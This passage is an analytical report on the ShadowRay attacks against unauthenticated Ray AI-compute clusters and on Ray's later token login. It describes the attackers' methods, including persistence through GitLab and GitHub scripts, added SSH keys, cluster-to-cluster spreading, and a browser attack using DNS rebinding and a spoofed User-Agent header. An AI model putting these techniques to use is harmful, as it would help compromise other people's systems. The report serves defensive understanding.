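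CISA's grading of the flaw is only weak evidence against Oligo's account of the first campaign. On 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo's report, CISA graded exploitation of the flaw as "poc" (proof of concept), which means that a method of attack is publicly known but there is no reliable evidence of real attacks. Flaws with such evidence are graded "active". MITRE's record still showed the "poc" grade in December 2025, after Oligo had reported a second campaign, so CISA had probably not revisited it.

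The security company TXOne Networks provides more independent evidence, although it too sells protection against such attacks. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, wrote that the company's monitoring first picked up attempts to exploit the flaw in April and May 2024. There were few attempts, and most tried to open a reverse shell. This confirms that attackers, perhaps the same ones as in Oligo's screenshots, were using the flaw, but only after Oligo had publicised it. It does not rule out earlier attacks, since intruders who first searched for Ray dashboards might never have touched TXOne's sensors. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists an exploitation record from Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs decoy machines, but the record dates from 25 December 2025, which leaves Oligo as the only source for the period before 26 March 2024.

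### Notices, advice and a port checker

Oligo said it had notified "numerous" companies and offered to help them with repairs, but it did not give a number. It advised everyone else, much as Anyscale and Bishop Fox had in 2023, to isolate the cluster and put a login in front of any dashboard that had to be reachable from outside. It also told owners to make the dashboard listen on a specific internal address, monitor their clusters for unusual behaviour, and use runtime tools like its own. Its list did not include replacing passwords and tokens.

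Some of the other advice did not address the problem. R Street recommended password managers and prompt patching, but the Jobs API didn't use passwords and had no patch to install. Censys told owners to upgrade to the latest version of Ray, but correctly noted that this would fix only the four companion flaws.

Anyscale responded on 27 March, the day after Oligo's report, with a free tool called the Ray Open Ports Checker. According to Anyscale's announcement, a cluster's owner ran a small program on a node to list the ports Ray was using. The program could then contact a server outside the cluster, run by Anyscale or by the owner, which tried to connect back to those ports. If a connection succeeded, the program printed a warning. The checker worked with every version of Ray, so owners did not have to upgrade first.

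Anyscale admitted that the checker could be wrong in both directions. It could miss an exposed dashboard if a firewall forwarded traffic from one external port to a different port on the machine, because the server would test the wrong external port and find it closed. It could also raise false alarms, because the server tested only whether something responded, not whether it was Ray or required a login. And since the tool checked only ports, a clean result did not mean that a cluster was free of miners or reverse shells.

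The checker also depended on owners knowing they had a reason to run it. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, another security vendor, complained to VentureBeat that the only protection for some critical components was "a note on the last page of the documentation". The checker helped only people who had read that note, by letting them test whether they had followed it.

Anyscale said that its paid hosted clusters were unaffected because they had authentication enabled. The free version of Ray still had none. Anyscale planned to include the checker in Ray 2.11, due in April 2024. The checker could alert owners to an open port, but they still had to close it themselves. TechTarget mistakenly called it an "authentication tool" and reported that Ray 2.11 would include authentication.

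## Renewed attacks and a login for Ray, 2025 and 2026

In early November 2025, Oligo found intruders using the open Jobs API again. Ray still had no login of its own. On 18 November, Oligo described the new attacks under the name ShadowRay 2.0, and Anyscale released a version of Ray with an optional login within about a week. A year later, the login was on by default for only some clusters.

### The second campaign

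Oligo attributed the new attacks to "entirely new threat actors" operating as IronErn440. It thought the campaign could have been active since September 2024 but did not say how it arrived at that date.

The attackers found clusters the same way the first intruders had, with a small test job that reported back through Interactsh. They then did much more with each cluster, using a program that got a list of every working node from Ray and ran malware on each one through Ray's own scheduler. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes. Oligo gave two figures for the yearly cost of renting it, $4 million and more than $3 million.

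The attackers also used compromised clusters to send test jobs to other exposed dashboards around the world. According to Oligo, when a test succeeded, the attackers received a callback and then sent the full program to the new victim. Oligo called this a self-propagating worm, but a true worm would infect the next machine without waiting for the attackers. They may well have automated their response to the callbacks. The scanning came from their victims' addresses, which made the attackers harder to trace.

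Oligo believes a language model wrote some of the malware because the code contained explanatory notes and pointless status messages that an attacker would have little reason to write. One comment mentioned suppressing warnings "inside payload as well", as if answering a request. The attackers later removed the comments. The style of the code is reasonable evidence that they used a model, but it doesn't show how much the model helped them. Ray's job logs also helped the attackers. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could read the logs, so when a program failed, the attackers could see the error message and correct the next version.

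They also made their access much harder to remove. Every 15 minutes, compromised machines downloaded and ran a script from the attackers' page on GitLab, a code-hosting site, so an owner who deleted only the miner might soon see it return. The attackers disguised miners as system services and added their own SSH key to those the machines accepted. They also edited the scripts that run when someone opens a command shell, a method that MITRE had listed, without evidence, for the first campaign.

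GitLab removed the attackers' account and files on 5 November, after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers were distributing malware from a new page on GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours. The removals interrupted their updates but did not close the Ray dashboards, so the attackers could still send jobs that used the new address.

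Several groups were now competing for the same processors. The IronErn440 attackers stopped other groups' miners, blocked connections to rival mining pools and changed firewall settings to keep other intruders out. One script looked for any program using more than a quarter of a machine's processing power, a level AI training routinely exceeds. Oligo says the competing groups often shut down legitimate work as well as each other's miners, so a victim could lose a training run. The IronErn440 attackers tried to avoid attention by using only about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors. In the pool they joined after moving to GitHub, they ranked first among just over 100 miners.

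The attackers also used compromised clusters for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server so it cannot respond to real users. Oligo described the targets as production websites, but noted that the attackers aimed at a port commonly used by mining pools. It suggested that they might have been attacking competitors or could offer the attacks for hire, but it reported no customers.

The evidence of data theft is stronger than in 2024. Oligo says the attackers took credentials that gave full administrative access to a company's production database, but doesn't say they copied the database. Another server gave them access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets, but Oligo says only that they could have taken such material. It claims the archive would expand to "petabytes", which would require compression of at least four thousand to one, far more than is possible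 for ordinary source code and AI models.

### The figure of 230,000 exposed servers

Oligo wrote that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a "few thousand" at the time of the first campaign. Elsewhere in the same report, it put the number at over 200,000 and called the rise tenfold. These figures are inconsistent, because a tenfold rise to 200,000 would mean starting from 20,000 servers, not a few thousand. Censys counted 315 hosts in March 2024, and a rise from that count to 230,000 would be about 730-fold.

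Growing use of Ray might explain part of a rise that large in 20 months, but probably not all of it. It is more likely that the companies counted different things. Oligo's charts came from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records how each address responds. A match means that the response resembled one from Ray, but doesn't establish that the address would accept a stranger's job.

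Oligo acknowledged that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers run to attract and study attackers. It said it had confirmed "a portion" of the total as vulnerable or already compromised, but gave no number for either group. Honeypots can inflate the total because some imitate many products at once and can turn up in searches for almost any of them, and a widely reported attack gives researchers a reason to set up more.

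Oligo's figure of 230,000 is therefore best treated as a count of addresses that resembled Ray. It doesn't exclude decoys or dashboards behind a login, and it doesn't group addresses by cluster, so it can't be used to work out how many clusters were open to attack or how quickly that number had grown.

### How the new login works

Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication. The owner creates a token, a secret random string, before starting the cluster and copies it to every node. Anyone who wants to submit a job also needs a copy. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, the server refuses any request whose token is missing or doesn't match the one the cluster started with. A person opening the dashboard pastes the token in once, and the browser remembers it for up to 30 days.

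This check would have blocked the attackers' usual way in, because Ray would have refused their test job before running any of it. It also covers the messages nodes send one another, so an intruder could not simply switch from the Jobs API to one of Ray's internal services.

Anyscale gives the release date as 26 November 2025, but Piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, lists 21 November, the day Anyscale announced the login. The package may therefore have been available a few days before the formal release.

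Work on the login started before Oligo's report, although either date makes it look like a response. Code changes by sampan-s-nayak (2025), a contributor to Ray, date from 16 October, and the project adopted one part of the work on 31 October. Oligo identified the new attacks in early November. The release also does not seem to have been rushed, since Ray had already published new versions on 10 and 29 October.

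In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, the announcement on Anyscale's blog, Saglam (2025) gave another reason for the change. Saglam wrote that relying on the network for protection was sufficient in trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Bishop Fox had made much the same point two years earlier.

The login was off unless the owner turned it on, although the announcement said it would initially "ship as an opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on unless the user turns it off. A cluster upgraded to 2.52.0 with no other changes still accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it.

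The login has other limits even when it is on. Ray's user guide says tokens do not expire and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs, so a former employee with a copy could keep using the cluster until its owner restarted it with a new token. Everyone shares the same token, so an owner cannot let one person only view jobs and another run them. Bishop Fox had criticised Ray's older certificate system for the same shortcoming.

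The token can also leak. Ray saves it in a plain-text file by default and sends it as plain text over any unencrypted connection. Someone watching the traffic could copy it and submit jobs as the owner. Ray's maintainers warn against exposing a cluster directly to the internet without encryption. They also recommend keeping the token in a file rather than an environment variable, because other programs can read environment variables. Intruders in both campaigns could find secrets in such variables.

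### The second CVE entry

On 26 November, the security company VulnCheck published CVE-2025-34351, which covers the decision to leave Ray's login off by default. VulnCheck's *anyscale ray token authentication disabled by default insecure configuration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and credits Jonathan Leitschuh with finding it. According to the description, Anyscale planned to turn the login on by default in a future release.

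VulnCheck withdrew the entry six days later at the request of MITRE, which oversees many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers. According to the notice in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the entry was withdrawn because it did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model" and because it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, the existing entry for the Jobs API flaw. The first reason was Anyscale's boundary argument from 2023.

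The conflict was a good reason to withdraw the new entry, because both entries concerned the same open interface. The reason based on Anyscale's security model is harder to defend. If an open Jobs API is not a vulnerability under that model, CVE-2023-48022 should not be in the catalogue either, but it still is. It is also unclear from the notice whether anyone applied the CVE Program's current rule on insecure defaults.

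After the withdrawal, a scanner that matches exact versions could miss a newer Ray cluster with the login off. CVE-2025-34351 had listed Ray 2.52.0 as affected, but NVD omits rejected entries from its search results by default, and the older entry still lists only two versions from 2023.

MITRE updated the older entry. CIRCL's copy of it, *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023), dated 17 December 2025, includes a note that users of Ray 2.52.0 and later "can choose to use token authentication". But MITRE describes the login as an option within a strictly controlled network and leaves Anyscale's objection in place. A copy of MITRE's record last modified on 24 October 2026 was still marked as disputed, and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* carries the same label.

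### An attack through the browser

Ray 2.52.0 also fixed a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which affected developers who had kept Ray off the internet. When a developer tests Ray on a laptop, normally only programs on that laptop can reach the dashboard. The web browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site the developer visits, so a malicious page could try to use the browser to send a job to Ray.

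Ray tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any whose User-Agent header, which identifies the program sending the request, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers usually do. According to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), Firefox and Safari let a page change this header, as the relevant web standard allows, while Chrome did not. Browsers also restrict how a page from one site can interact with another site. Attackers could get around this restriction with DNS rebinding, in which a domain name first leads to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine. Because the name stays the same, the browser treats the two as one site.

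Together, these tricks let a web page submit a job to Ray and run commands on the developer's machine without the developer clicking on anything. According to OSV's *CVE 2025 62593*, a malicious advertisement was enough, so the attack could also come from a respectable site.

This flaw exposed a gap in Anyscale's argument about the network boundary. A developer could keep strangers' machines away from Ray, as the company advised, and still run a stranger's code. Anyscale treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, although the attack reached the same interface as ShadowRay. The difference was that Ray already had a defense meant specifically to keep web pages out, and it had failed.

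The repair took more than one attempt. According to Ray's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Build* (2025), version 2.52.1 strengthened the check for browsers. In February 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) described another gap in versions up to 2.53.0. Ray blocked web pages from submitting jobs but not from deleting them or shutting down Serve, the part of Ray that makes models available to users. The consequences were less serious, with a severity of 6.5. Requiring a token would have stopped these attacks too, because a malicious page could not read or guess it.

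On 17 August 2026, CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal civilian agencies until 20 August to fix it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reported that attackers could also use the flaw against Ray installations near the developer's machine on the network. Saglam called the listing accurate and urged users of older versions to upgrade, as the fix had been available for almost nine months.

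The listing is evidence that attackers had used the browser flaw, but it does not add to the count of ShadowRay's victims. The ShadowRay attackers sent jobs directly to exposed clusters, so upgrading to 2.52.0 without turning on the login would not have stopped them.

### Turning the login on by default

Two days after the CISA listing, Saglam wrote that the login was still "opt-in" and that Anyscale was working towards making it the default. Ray 2.59.0 turned the login on by default for local clusters, which run on one machine. Pepy, a site that tracks downloads of Python packages, lists the release date as 2 October 2026.

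When a Python program starts a new local cluster, Ray 2.59 creates a token if none exists and uses it automatically. This helps protect developers against attacks through the browser. It does much less to prevent ShadowRay attacks, because outsiders usually cannot reach a local cluster anyway.

Operators usually start larger clusters with a command that launches the head node. With that command, Ray 2.59 turns on the login only if the machine already has a token. Otherwise, it starts the cluster without a login and writes a warning in the log. A newly rented cloud machine often has no token unless the owner has added one. If its dashboard is exposed, strangers can still submit jobs, and an automated setup may run for months without anyone reading the warning.

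Anyscale had reason not to require the login everywhere at once, because a sudden change could stop existing clusters from working. Every node and every program that connects to a cluster needs the same token. Even in Ray 2.59, a machine can join a cluster that uses the login only if its owner has turned the login on for that machine too.

Ray 2.61 is due to turn the login on by default for all clusters. According to Ray's guide for that version, the command that starts a head node will fail if it finds no token. Ray's tool for launching clusters on rented machines will create a token and distribute it to the nodes. Owners will still be able to turn the login off, but they will have to do so on every node, and the head node will log a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code.

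That version had not come out by 29 November 2026, three years after Anyscale first promised a login. The newest release on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, was 2.60.1.

Older versions will probably remain in use after 2.61 appears, and a new default cannot protect a cluster until its owner upgrades. According to Pepy's figures from autumn 2026, eight releases between 2.53.0 and 2.58.0 made up more than half of Ray's downloads over the previous quarter. All eight include the login but leave it off by default. The figures include automated downloads, so they do not measure how many clusters run each version.
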